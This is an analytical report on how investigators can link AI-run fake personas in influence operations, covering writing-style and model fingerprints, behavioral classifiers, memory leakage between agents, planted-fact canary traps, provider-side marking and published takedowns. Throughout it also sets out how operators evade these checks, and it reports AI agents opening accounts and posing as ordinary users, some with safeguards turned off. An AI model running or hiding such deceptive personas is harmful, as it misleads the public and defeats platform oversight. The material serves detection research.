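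Inventing different biographies doesn't solve the problem either. For *Synonymix* (2026), a model wrote life stories for many personas. The facts differed, but several stories mentioned a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor, and the structure and style were very similar. Asking the model for less likely answers did not remove the resemblance.

An operator could instead give the model material from real people. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants supplied notes for texts such as an apology letter, and a model wrote the drafts. Two drafts for the same person were no more alike in style than drafts for different people, so the notes did not give each person a recognizable voice. But the model was not told to imitate them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested deliberate imitation from writing samples and found that models struggled to reproduce everyday authors' styles,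 especially in informal writing, which most personas need.

A persona can change the content of a text more than its style. In *LLMpedia*, function words barely changed between personas, but the left-leaning and conservative personas named different people in articles on the same subject. An investigator who compares only topics or opinions could therefore miss a similarity in style.

### Why a shared model does not prove a shared operator

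Many unrelated people use the same few models, so the fact that two accounts use the same model is only weak evidence that they share an operator. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably an investigator can identify the model and how many other accounts use it.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well a classifier could identify which of eight models wrote a text. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After another model paraphrased the whole text, accuracy fell to 72%. Removing formatting, capital letters, punctuation and some words at each end of the paraphrase reduced it to 56%. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

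These results probably overstate what an investigator could do with social media posts, because about 95% of the texts were longer than 50 words and the classifier only had to choose among eight known models. Some of the evidence, such as formatting, is also easy to remove. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) notes that in the earlier five-model test, formatting alone identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the best classifier. Posts on many platforms have no headings or bullet points. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that fingerprints depend on the prompt and generation settings, both of which an operator can change for each persona.

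Even a perfect fingerprint of a model would often be weak evidence of who runs an account. Suppose all of an operator's personas use one model and an investigator can identify that model's texts without error. The table shows what share of the pairs of accounts using that model would belong to the operator.

| Other accounts using the model | 10 personas | 100 personas | 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
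| 2,900 | 0.001% | 0.11% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 25% | 83% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a popular model and ten personas, the shared fingerprint is almost worthless, but it becomes much better evidence as the operator adds personas.

An operator might create a rare fingerprint by accident. Modarres and colleagues found that they could tell a model's output from that of the same model after a small amount of extra training. An operator who trains a private copy on campaign material could therefore give all its personas a style that no one else's accounts have. An investigator would still have to notice this unfamiliar style without a sample from the model to compare it with.

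### Whether AI personas are too consistent

AI personas may also leave a trace by staying in character too well. Olejnik (2025) tested this in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, using four small models that can run on ordinary computers. Each model played eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic, motivational moderate. The personas replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Half of the replies responded to the original post, and the other half responded to the comment that had persuaded the original poster.

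The experiment produced 11,520 replies and no refusals. Another language model rated how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics, and the typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Scores for political consistency varied little across topics. The standard deviation was at most about 6% of the average for half of the personas, but it reached 23% for one.

Arguing made the personas' language more extreme. Far-left and far-right personas used strongly ideological language in 42% to 64% of their replies to original posts, depending on the model, and in 69% to 85% of their replies to persuasive comments.

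Olejnik suggests that investigators look for accounts whose views and rhetoric stay unusually stable across many subjects. The experiment did not test this detection method, and it had no human replies, so it can't show that the personas were more consistent than people. Committed partisans may also give the same kind of answer in 180 discussions. The judge may have made the personas look steadier than they were, since it used a coarse five-point scale and was a version of one of the models being tested.

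Even if the pattern distinguishes AI from people, it would not show which AI personas are linked. All four models became more extreme in arguments, so personas run by unrelated operators could show the same pattern. An operator could also make a persona less consistent by writing changes of mood or opinion into its instructions.

### Simulated agents that coordinate without orders

An AI operator could try to avoid signs of coordination by running each persona as a separate agent and never letting the agents communicate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested what such agents do in a simulated social network where AI ran every account. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, whose profiles came from real Twitter users.

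The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the campaign agents had the same goal but did not know who else was working toward it. In the second, they knew their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results together every five rounds and voted on what to do next. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, with 50 rounds per run.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
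|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts that boosted another campaign agent | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of possible connections within the campaign | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |

The shared goal alone produced most of the resemblance. Even when the agents didn't know their teammates, they wrote similar posts and boosted one another far more than chance would explain. Knowing their teammates strengthened this almost as much as planning together did. When the agents planned together, some recommended that everyone use the same key phrases, which an operator trying to hide the links would want to avoid.

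The researchers didn't tell these agents to hide, however, and at first only the agents knew the hashtag they all promoted. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of coordination, because half of the ordinary agents supported the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Independent agents who all supported the candidate would be a better comparison, since they would write similar posts too. Every run used ten campaign agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hundred would coordinate more tightly or split into less similar groups.

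### A real network that used ChatGPT

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test on a real AI-written network. It compared 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write posts and spread cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content with an equal number of genuine accounts.

The method turns an account's history into a string of symbols for actions, such as posting, reposting and replying, and for content, such as links and images. It splits the string into sessions at long pauses, then measures how much each session differs from the next. A classifier compares the resulting pattern of changes with those of labeled accounts.

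The method reached an F1 score of 0.94. Two simpler methods reached 0.99, one by looking for accounts that reposted the same things and the other by looking for synchronized activity. A search for shared hashtags reached only 0.34. ChatGPT had varied the bots' text, but their operator had left them boosting one another and posting on timelines unlike those of real people. The network was easy to detect because the operator had not taken the free steps that defeated similar detectors in *TeleTwin*, so the result is weak evidence about how detectable a more careful network would be.

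### Behavior in older operations run by people

The same method did better than the other methods on 32 older Twitter campaigns, which people ran with varying amounts of automation. Its average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the method based on synchronized activity, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for reposts. Its F1 on individual campaigns ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change their behavior to a similar degree from one session to the next, even when they posted at different times.

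In these tests, the classifier judged each account after seeing the correct labels of all the others, so it is better suited to extending a list of exposed personas than to finding an unknown group. The researchers also used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, which makes the task look easier than it would be on a platform. An F1 of 0.88 corresponds to errors on roughly 12% of accounts. At that rate, among 10,000 accounts that include 100 personas, the classifier would flag about 88 accounts correctly and 1,188 falsely. If 1,000 of the accounts were personas, it would flag about 880 correctly and 1,080 falsely. A much larger share of its flags would then be correct, even though the classifier would be no more accurate.

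In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization whose staff posed as ordinary users, and compared them with almost 12,000 other accounts active between 2015 and 2018. They recorded only what each account did, for example whether it started a discussion, commented on one or replied to a comment, and how it responded to other users' reactions.

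The best behavioral classifier had an F1 of 94.9%, averaged over the two kinds of account, compared with 91.2% for one that read the text. The advantage was greatest for new accounts. After only three actions, a behavioral classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. Replacing a tenth of the actions with random ones reduced the behavioral classifier's score by only about one percentage point.

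This method labels accounts one at a time and doesn't show that any two are linked, but the patterns it found suggest a division of labor. Fifty accounts mostly started discussions, 31 mainly commented on them, and the remaining 18 behaved more like ordinary users. An investigator who expected all of an operator's personas to behave alike could mistake these three groups for separate networks.

The Russian accounts rarely replied to other comments, perhaps because holding conversations takes staff more time than starting new ones. An operator using AI might not leave this pattern, because language models can write replies with little staff time. That could make its accounts harder to detect, since the three accounts that the behavioral classifier consistently missed rarely started discussions and mostly replied. Their posts weren't clearly Russian propaganda either, so Reddit may have identified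 them from technical data that outside researchers can't see, or may have listed them by mistake.

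## Testing whether personas share knowledge

An operator can give every persona its own voice and schedule, but shared knowledge can still link them. Suppose an investigator invents a bakery, mentions it to one persona in a private message, and a week later sees an apparently unrelated account recommend it. The name probably passed from the first account to the second.

Two accounts can also share a rare mistake. If one in 1,000 independent accounts would get a certain date wrong, a given pair would both get it wrong about once in a million. But two strangers who read the same faulty web page will make the same mistake, so their errors may not be independent.

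The order in which accounts learn things is usually weaker evidence, because news reaches most people in roughly the same order. A matching order is informative mainly when it is unusual, such as when both accounts mention Thursday's story days before Monday's. Two accounts would mention the same five stories in the same order only once in 120 times if each came across them in random order, but matches are more common with real news.

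### What can leak under each memory arrangement

Software that runs AI agents often saves notes from earlier conversations, finds the ones that seem relevant and adds them to the model's instructions. These notes serve as the agent's memory, and an operator can arrange them in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What can leak | What coordination it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store | Anything a persona learns and saves | Personas can keep their stories straight, take over one another's conversations and reuse arguments that worked |
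| Separate memories under a common planner | Whatever the planner learns from one persona and puts in another's instructions | The planner can assign targets, set times and change the message |
| Full isolation | Nothing learned after the personas start | Personas can follow only the goals and plans they started with |

Fully isolated personas still resemble each other when they share a goal, as simulated campaign agents did without knowing their teammates. Isolating personas also requires separating more than their memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents lost access to their memory system and then passed goals to later agents through shared files.

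An operator might compromise by letting personas share general lessons but not personal details. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a memory system that separates reusable experience from each user's preferences. But a lesson can reveal its source. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves one scientist's preferred methods in a research group's common playbook. When a colleague later asks about the group's activities, the agent may disclose the scientist's unpublished work.

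### How much leaks in experiments

Researchers have measured these leaks mainly in systems that serve several honest users, such as office assistants, rather than in covert networks. In those systems, each user's agent corresponds roughly to a persona.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gave each member of a simulated workplace team an AI agent and labeled every fact with the people allowed to know it. The agents were strongly instructed to protect privacy, but had to exchange information to complete a task, such as scheduling meetings. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. A fact counts as leaked if, in any of three runs, it reached the agent of someone not allowed to know it, or memory that agent could read.

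| Memory | Facts leaked, with a coordinator | Facts leaked, no coordinator | Needed facts gathered, with a coordinator | Needed facts gathered, no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10.1% | 13.4% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Shared | 34.8% | 34.4% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 36.5% | 33.9% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

Shared memory roughly tripled the leaks, but it helped the agents find what they needed and at least halved the number of messages between them. An operator that separates its personas' memories would probably lose some of that efficiency. The leak figures measure what reached the wrong agent internally, not how often that agent would repeat it to an outsider.

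An agent can have a fact and rarely use it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users and gave an agent the five notes that best matched each task. For 84.7% of the apps the agent needed, those notes included someone else's login. But when the notes were written as ordinary records of past sessions, DeepSeek Flash never used another user's account in 60 runs.

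The researchers then replaced the user's login with another person's and presented it as the user's, which made mistakes much more likely. Seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. In a separate comparison using notes about earlier sessions, naming the login's owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. An operator could similarly label every note with the persona it belongs to and keep a shared store with few leaks. Only dividing the store by user kept other people's logins out of the instructions entirely.

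Shared memory can also spread mistakes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, planted 34 conventions that made sense for one user but not for others, such as taking "last year" to mean the past 12 months. They gave GPT-4o related tasks from other users, choosing only tasks it had completed correctly without the convention. The convention changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. Personas that share a memory like this could all publish the same miscalculated statistic.

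Cleaning the notes before saving them reduced the rate to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only to 33% and 41% in two hospital databases. In the databases, the conventions survived in saved code, which the cleaning didn't rewrite. Nearly all the failures in one database were confident wrong answers rather than visible errors, so an operator might not notice that its personas shared a mistake.

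None of these experiments tests how leakage changes as a group grows from ten to a thousand. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists an 85-scenario version of *PiSAs* as having only four to ten users per scenario. The closest test, *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), compared groups of four, five and six agents. One agent received a document containing private details, and another tried to obtain them over up to ten rounds of conversation.

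Larger groups generally leaked slightly less. With Llama-3.1-70B and agents connected in a ring, leakage fell from 24.4% with four agents to 17.0% with six, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 and every agent connected to every other, it rose from 16.5% to 18.7%. Distance between agents mattered more than group size. In a chain of six Llama agents, 21.8% of the details leaked from the first agent to its neighbor, but only 1.3% reached the last agent. The agent seeking the details was part of the group, whereas an outside investigator would see only what personas post or say.

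### The arithmetic of a planted fact

A canary trap finds the source of a leak by giving each suspect a different version of the same information and seeing which version gets out. An investigator can test for linked personas in a similar way, by telling one suspected persona a harmless, distinctive detail and watching whether other accounts repeat it.

Suppose each of the other linked personas has a 1% chance of repeating the detail, and each of 100,000 ordinary accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it by coincidence. The investigator should expect 0.1 false hits, however many personas there are.

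| Personas | Expected true hits | Chance of at least one true hit | Share of expected hits that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 × 1% = 0.09 | 8.6% | 47% |
| 100 | 99 × 1% = 0.99 | 63% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 999 × 1% = 9.99 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, larger groups are much easier to detect. To grow from 100 personas to 1,000 without increasing the expected number of hits, the operator would have to cut the leak rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Labeling notes might not cut it that far. If planted details leaked at the rate of 1 in 305 seen with labeled logins, 1,000 personas would still produce about three hits. This comparison is rough because the experiment involved logins and deliberately provoked mistakes.

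Recovering the other personas is harder, because ten hits leave 989 of them unidentified. If every persona is equally likely to leak each time, an investigator would need to plant 69 separate facts to catch half of them, and would also get about seven false hits. Counting only accounts that repeat at least two of the facts would almost eliminate false hits, but it would identify only about 150 personas.

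Repeating the test helps less with a small group. With ten personas, 11 planted facts would produce about one true hit and 1.1 false ones. The investigator also has to start with an account that belongs to the operator, which is much harder to find when there are only ten.

The leak rate may also fall as the group grows, because the planted note makes up a smaller share of the shared store. Suppose each persona saves 100 notes there and the software picks five at random for each post. It would pick a particular note for 0.5% of posts with ten personas, but only 0.005% with 1,000. If each of the other personas posted once, the note would be used in about 0.05 posts on average in either case, so a larger group would be no easier to detect. Real systems choose notes by relevance instead, so an investigator could ask other suspected accounts about local bakeries, without naming the invented one,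 and the planted note might come up even in a very large store.

### Choosing a fact that will travel

A planted detail is more likely to spread if it seems useful. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of systems with separate agents, personal details unrelated to the task reached the wrong person's agent 0.9% of the time, compared with 15.1% for private details attached to useful facts. Personas promoting a protest might therefore ignore an invented bakery but pass on an invented meeting place near the route. Liu and colleagues found that times and places leaked most, while names and official identity numbers leaked least.

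The detail should be tied to a name and shouldn't contradict the model's existing knowledge. An invented place with its own name meets both conditions. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether private examples leak from a model's instructions, suggests random characters, rare words or false facts such as the sun rising in the west. Random characters would look suspicious in a conversation, and *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that models tend to correct planted facts that conflict with their knowledge. It also reports that planted items carried over only when they were tied to a name.

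### When unrelated accounts know the same things

Like a shared writing style, shared knowledge doesn't prove that accounts are linked, because unrelated accounts often use the same model or models trained on the same data. If a popular model gives the same wrong date 30% of the time and 2,900 unrelated accounts use it, about 870 of them could make that mistake when asked. Long conversations may make unrelated accounts even more alike. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character drifts toward the one its training reinforced most.

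The investigator can avoid this problem by inventing a fact and telling it to only one account, because no model could have learned it in training. Combining randomly chosen words is a safer way to invent the fact than asking a popular model, since other accounts using that model might come up with the same one.

Even a true hit shows only that information passed between two accounts. The accounts may belong to friends, or to unrelated customers of a service that pools its customers' memories. An investigator would need other evidence to show that the same operator runs both.

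### Public spread and full isolation

The test works only while the detail stays private. If the first persona posts it publicly, unrelated accounts can copy it. Suppose this raises the chance that an ordinary account repeats the detail from one in a million to one in 1,000. Then 100,000 ordinary accounts produce about 100 false hits, compared with about 10 true hits from 1,000 personas. The investigator should count only repetitions from before the detail became public. An operator who suspects a trap can defeat the test by publishing the detail immediately.

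The test can't detect personas that are fully isolated from each other. If nothing passes between them, there will be no true hits, whether there are ten personas or 1,000, and any hits will be false. A lack of hits therefore can't clear a suspect. Even with a 1% leak rate, a group of 100 would produce no true hits 37% of the time.

An AI provider may still be able to link isolated personas, even if they never shared a memory. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes that an authorized investigator place distinctive content where an agent will read it, then ask the provider which customer's requests contained it. If content given to several personas appears under one customer account, that is evidence of a common operator.

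An exact phrase or reference number works almost perfectly as a marker if the operator isn't trying to hide. But an operator who is trying to hide can use software to paraphrase incoming messages before they reach the provider. To deal with this, the researchers mark a conversation with a secret combination of ordinary features, such as the speaker's mood, topic and habits of speech. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of conversations, one in 1,000 would contain three chosen features by chance, but only one in a billion would contain nine. Removing the features also removes information the agent needs to reply well.

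An operator could spread its personas across provider accounts, but an investigator can still find matches in a large group by testing enough personas. With 1,000 personas divided evenly among 100 accounts, two randomly chosen personas have only a 0.9% chance of sharing an account. But if the investigator marks conversations with 20 personas, there are 190 pairs to compare, with an expected 1.7 matches. The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines. It can also link unrelated people who use the same chatbot app, because the app may send all their requests through one account.

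### Contradictions in long conversations

Personas may also expose themselves by forgetting who they are supposed to be. Olejnik's personas stayed in character in single replies, but this is harder in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the growing conversation outweighed those instructions. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes models as good at short-term recall but poor at keeping track of information over long conversations.

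*SPASM* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Before each turn, the researchers ask a separate copy of the model the same questions about its persona and compare its answers with the original ones. An investigator could ask a suspect similar questions weeks apart, but would have to do so in the conversation itself, where the operator might notice the repetition.

A persona that changes its home town is probably fake, but the change links it to another account only if the new details match that account's persona. A shared memory could cause such a match, but drift within one conversation normally wouldn't. None of these studies measured how often one persona takes on another's biography.

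### Limits on probing real users

Planting facts means deceiving people who may have done nothing wrong. If one account in 100 is a persona, an investigator who tests 1,000 random accounts will mislead about 990 ordinary users. It is therefore better to narrow the list with other traces first.

The detail also has to be harmless if someone believes it. An invented bakery might waste a person's afternoon, but a false polling place could keep someone from voting, and an invented meeting place could send protesters somewhere unsafe. An investigator should not pretend to be a friend to draw out private information, either.

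Searching a provider's records raises further privacy concerns because it covers other customers' conversations. Chocron and colleagues would have the provider accept requests only from authorized bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, and limit and record those requests. The provider would search a short period and return only the matches, so the investigator would not see unrelated conversations.

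## What exposed AI-assisted networks in practice

Investigators usually found the published AI-assisted networks by starting with a tip, or with an AI company's records of what its customers had asked for, and comparing accounts afterwards. In most cases, they did not search a whole population of accounts for a linked group. This limits what we can learn from these cases about scale, because neither starting point depends much on how many personas the operator runs.

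### The published cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an older case. OpenAI reported others in February, June, August and October 2026. The October cases are Dark Clark, a Russian operation built around a fake think tank, and Bogus Bylines, an Iranian one built around invented journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. The New York Times reported another group of campaigns in September 2026, and Ynet and The Indian Express published the details.

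Both AI companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale published by the Brookings Institution. Category One content stayed on one platform, Category Three content reached several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content reached mainstream media. Parts of one operation can have different ratings. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives Category Four for the articles in Bogus Bylines and Category Two for its social media comments.

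| Network | Personas or fronts | Time active | What AI did | Who found it | What exposed it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire service | Over 100 X and Facebook accounts | Undisclosed | Wrote posts; chose when to like, share or comment | Anthropic | Provider's records | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| LKM Company | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | From mid-2025; end undisclosed | Wrote and rewrote articles | Anthropic | Near-identical articles minutes apart; shared hosting | Category Two |
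| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | Undisclosed | Built the software; rewrote news | Anthropic | Provider's records | Category Two |
| UAE-directed network | About 300 accounts | Undisclosed | Wrote reports, profiles and testimony | Anthropic | Provider's records | Category Three |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 active accounts of 10,000 bought | Undisclosed | Chose topics, wrote and posted | US intelligence and platforms | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
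| Iranian agent campaign | Undisclosed | First half of 2026 | Opened accounts and posted | US intelligence, technology companies and researchers | Undisclosed | Nearly 80,000 followers |
| Fish Food | At least six X and four Telegram accounts | Undisclosed | Wrote batches of comments | OpenAI | Several accounts posting text from one prompt | Category Three |
| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Almost 200 accounts removed; total undisclosed | From late October 2025 | Edited status reports | OpenAI; platforms removed accounts separately | One user's reports; a rare hashtag | Almost no engagement |
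| Tech and Tariffs | Undisclosed | Some accounts from late 2025; reported June 2026 | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | OpenAI; X suspended some accounts separately | Provider's records; reposts and a shared target | Category One |
| International Burke Institute | One institute and a dozen Telegram channels; other accounts undisclosed | Website from February 2025; reported August 2026 | Wrote promotional posts; made logos | OpenAI | AI-written posts that led to the rest | Category Three |
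| Dark Clark | One think tank and its fake manager; other personas undisclosed | Undisclosed | Wrote internal reports and some forgeries | OpenAI | Internal reports | Category Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Seven journalists; commenting accounts undisclosed | July 2025 to October 2026 | Edited articles; wrote pitches and comments | OpenAI | Provider's records; location data for one persona | Category Four (articles), Two (comments) |
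| No Bell | One invented author and several Facebook Pages | Undisclosed | Wrote articles and posts | Meta, then OpenAI | A lead from Meta, details undisclosed | Category Four |
| University of Zurich experiment | At least 13 Reddit accounts | About four months | Wrote comments | The researchers disclosed it | Nothing | Over 1,000 comments |

The networks' sizes are hard to compare. LKM had about 390 linked sites and accounts, but only about 320 if each news site and its matching X account count as one persona. Neither figure includes the invented journalists whose names appeared on the articles.

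### Campaigns run by AI agents

In Anthropic's 2025 case, Claude decided whether each of the operator's accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The agents in the New York Times report did more of the work. According to The Indian Express, operators in Iran, China and Israel used freely available Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics. Anews adds that the campaigns were relatively crude but among the first known cases in which agents using Chinese models handled nearly the whole process.

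US officials and researchers traced two of the campaigns to private companies in Israel. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware maker NSO founded in 2023. According to Ynet, co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents using the DeepSeek model had run about 1,000 of them. Some agents supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in arguments about the Israeli election and others opposed him, so grouping the accounts by political opinion would have split the network in two.

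Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work a defensive experiment, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the model had chosen the topics and wording itself, and conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Meta called the work an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said its automated systems had removed most of them.

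Meta's systems may have detected each fake account separately, or they may have caught a few and followed the links to the rest. Only the second would be evidence that the network's size helped expose it. The roughly 9,000 idle accounts posted nothing for outside researchers to compare, so only the seller or the platforms could have linked them.

It is also unclear how long the network lasted. Ynet reports that US intelligence and the platforms had noticed it by early 2026, while The Indian Express dates the campaign to the summer.

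The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of accounts, since it could mean an average of 80 followers for 1,000 accounts or 8,000 for ten. One person may also have followed several accounts.

Because operators can run such models privately, investigators could not count on an AI company's records to find these accounts.

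### Networks found by comparing accounts

The network run by LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, is the clearest example of discovery through links between a network's sites. Anthropic detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when several of the agency's news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The operator had varied the tone for different regional audiences but not the story or the timing.

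The sites also shared hosting behind a single deployment, which let Anthropic tie all of them, about 70, to one operator account. The agency had registered the domains within ten weeks, and most of the fake X accounts dated from June and July 2025. Seventy sites form 2,415 pairs, and an investigator needs only one suspicious pair to start looking. But Anthropic was already investigating influence operations in the region and may have noticed the matching articles only for that reason.

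Investigators can also start from known personas and look for accounts connected to them. In June 2026, OpenAI began with X accounts that had posted text written with ChatGPT and found a second group that apparently had not. The second group had been falsely claiming that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Accounts in this group reposted one of the first group's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours.

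A shared target is weak evidence of a link by itself, but OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared inauthentic. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help. This operation and an earlier Chinese network also posted the same image of the Philippine president, but OpenAI said this was not enough to establish that the two were connected.

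A rare hashtag helped OpenAI trace the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign, but it refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report that named the hashtag. OpenAI then found small numbers of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

Other accounts soon used a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag with the same memes, and one YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions. Ten months earlier, an X account that used the original hashtag had posted nine replies attacking a human rights group and a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. These replies linked two campaigns with different targets. Using new accounts for each campaign would have avoided this link.

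An older example is fox8, the network of 1,140 ChatGPT-powered Twitter bots later used to test behavioral detectors. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Some bots had posted these refusals by mistake. Many of the bots promoted the same few websites, which led the researchers to the rest of the network.

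### Tips and AI companies' records

Tips, which spare investigators from having to find a first persona among many accounts, led Anthropic to two of its nine cases. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner pointed it to a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was using Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, a Russian operation aimed at African audiences, after a lead from Meta.

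Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. In its 2025 case, it used classifiers that flag harmful requests and software that groups and summarizes large numbers of conversations to find patterns of misuse.

Companies can find operators this way partly because operators who use AI to vary their public posts still repeat their instructions to it. In hundreds of sessions, the person running the UAE-directed network gave Claude the same document setting out a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. A Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but this hid little because a program called "fake_news_3.py" made the same unusual request each time, for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions.

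People who use separate accounts can still leave traces that link them. Anthropic linked at least four people to an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They did not share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination, but they used the same AI agent platform and working instructions. An outside researcher could not have seen those instructions.

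Operators also tell chatbots things they would never post. Three Iranian operators hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. In Dark Clark, the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this shortcut helped get them caught.

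An AI company can identify its customers from its records more reliably than it can identify their personas. Anthropic knew what the Bangladeshi operator had generated and saw matching videos on several channels, but could not identify all the channels that published the output. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI could match posts on apparently unrelated accounts to a single prompt but could not establish how the text had reached those accounts. The accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated, so some may have had other content suppliers or belonged to genuine users.

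### Personas that gave themselves away

Some of the evidence came from carelessly run accounts. One of the seven Bogus Bylines journalists was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency page placed the account in Iran, and that X showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia.

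OpenAI found 53 articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", No Bell's invented author. He claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

The location of the Hoskins account is not enough to identify the other six journalists. In the Burke Institute case, the Telegram channel "American Observer" promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The wording suggested that its author was not a native English speaker, but the link to the other channels came from ChatGPT's records. According to OpenAI, one user had generated logos for a dozen channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their activity.

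University of Zurich researchers used AI-written accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, to test how well AI could change people's minds. Some accounts claimed invented personal histories, including that of a rape survivor. Reddit removed a few accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in 2025. The 13 accounts that the moderators then listed had posted for months without the forum recognizing them as a group, so an operator with no reason to disclose them might have kept using them.

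### Whether larger networks were found sooner

Only a few cases have both a known size and usable dates. The table uses the earliest known date for each network and the date investigators noticed or reported it.

| Network | Size | Earliest known date | Exposure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 accounts | May 2026 (website only) | August 2026 at the latest | Under 4 months |
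| LKM Company | About 390 sites and accounts | June 2025 | Signs in September 2025 | About 3 months |
| International Burke Institute | About a dozen channels, plus other accounts | February 2025 | August 2026 | About 18 months |
| Bogus Bylines | Seven journalists, plus commenting accounts | July 2025 | October 2026 | About 15 months |
| Trolling Stone | Six Facebook Pages, plus commenting accounts | October 2025 | February 2026 | About 4 months |

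The two large networks seem to have lasted three or four months, while two of the smaller ones lasted more than a year. Trolling Stone, a campaign in Argentina defending an alleged Russian cult leader, may be an exception to this pattern. OpenAI reported it about four months after its Facebook Pages appeared, but didn't say how many accounts posted its comments, so the network may not have been small.

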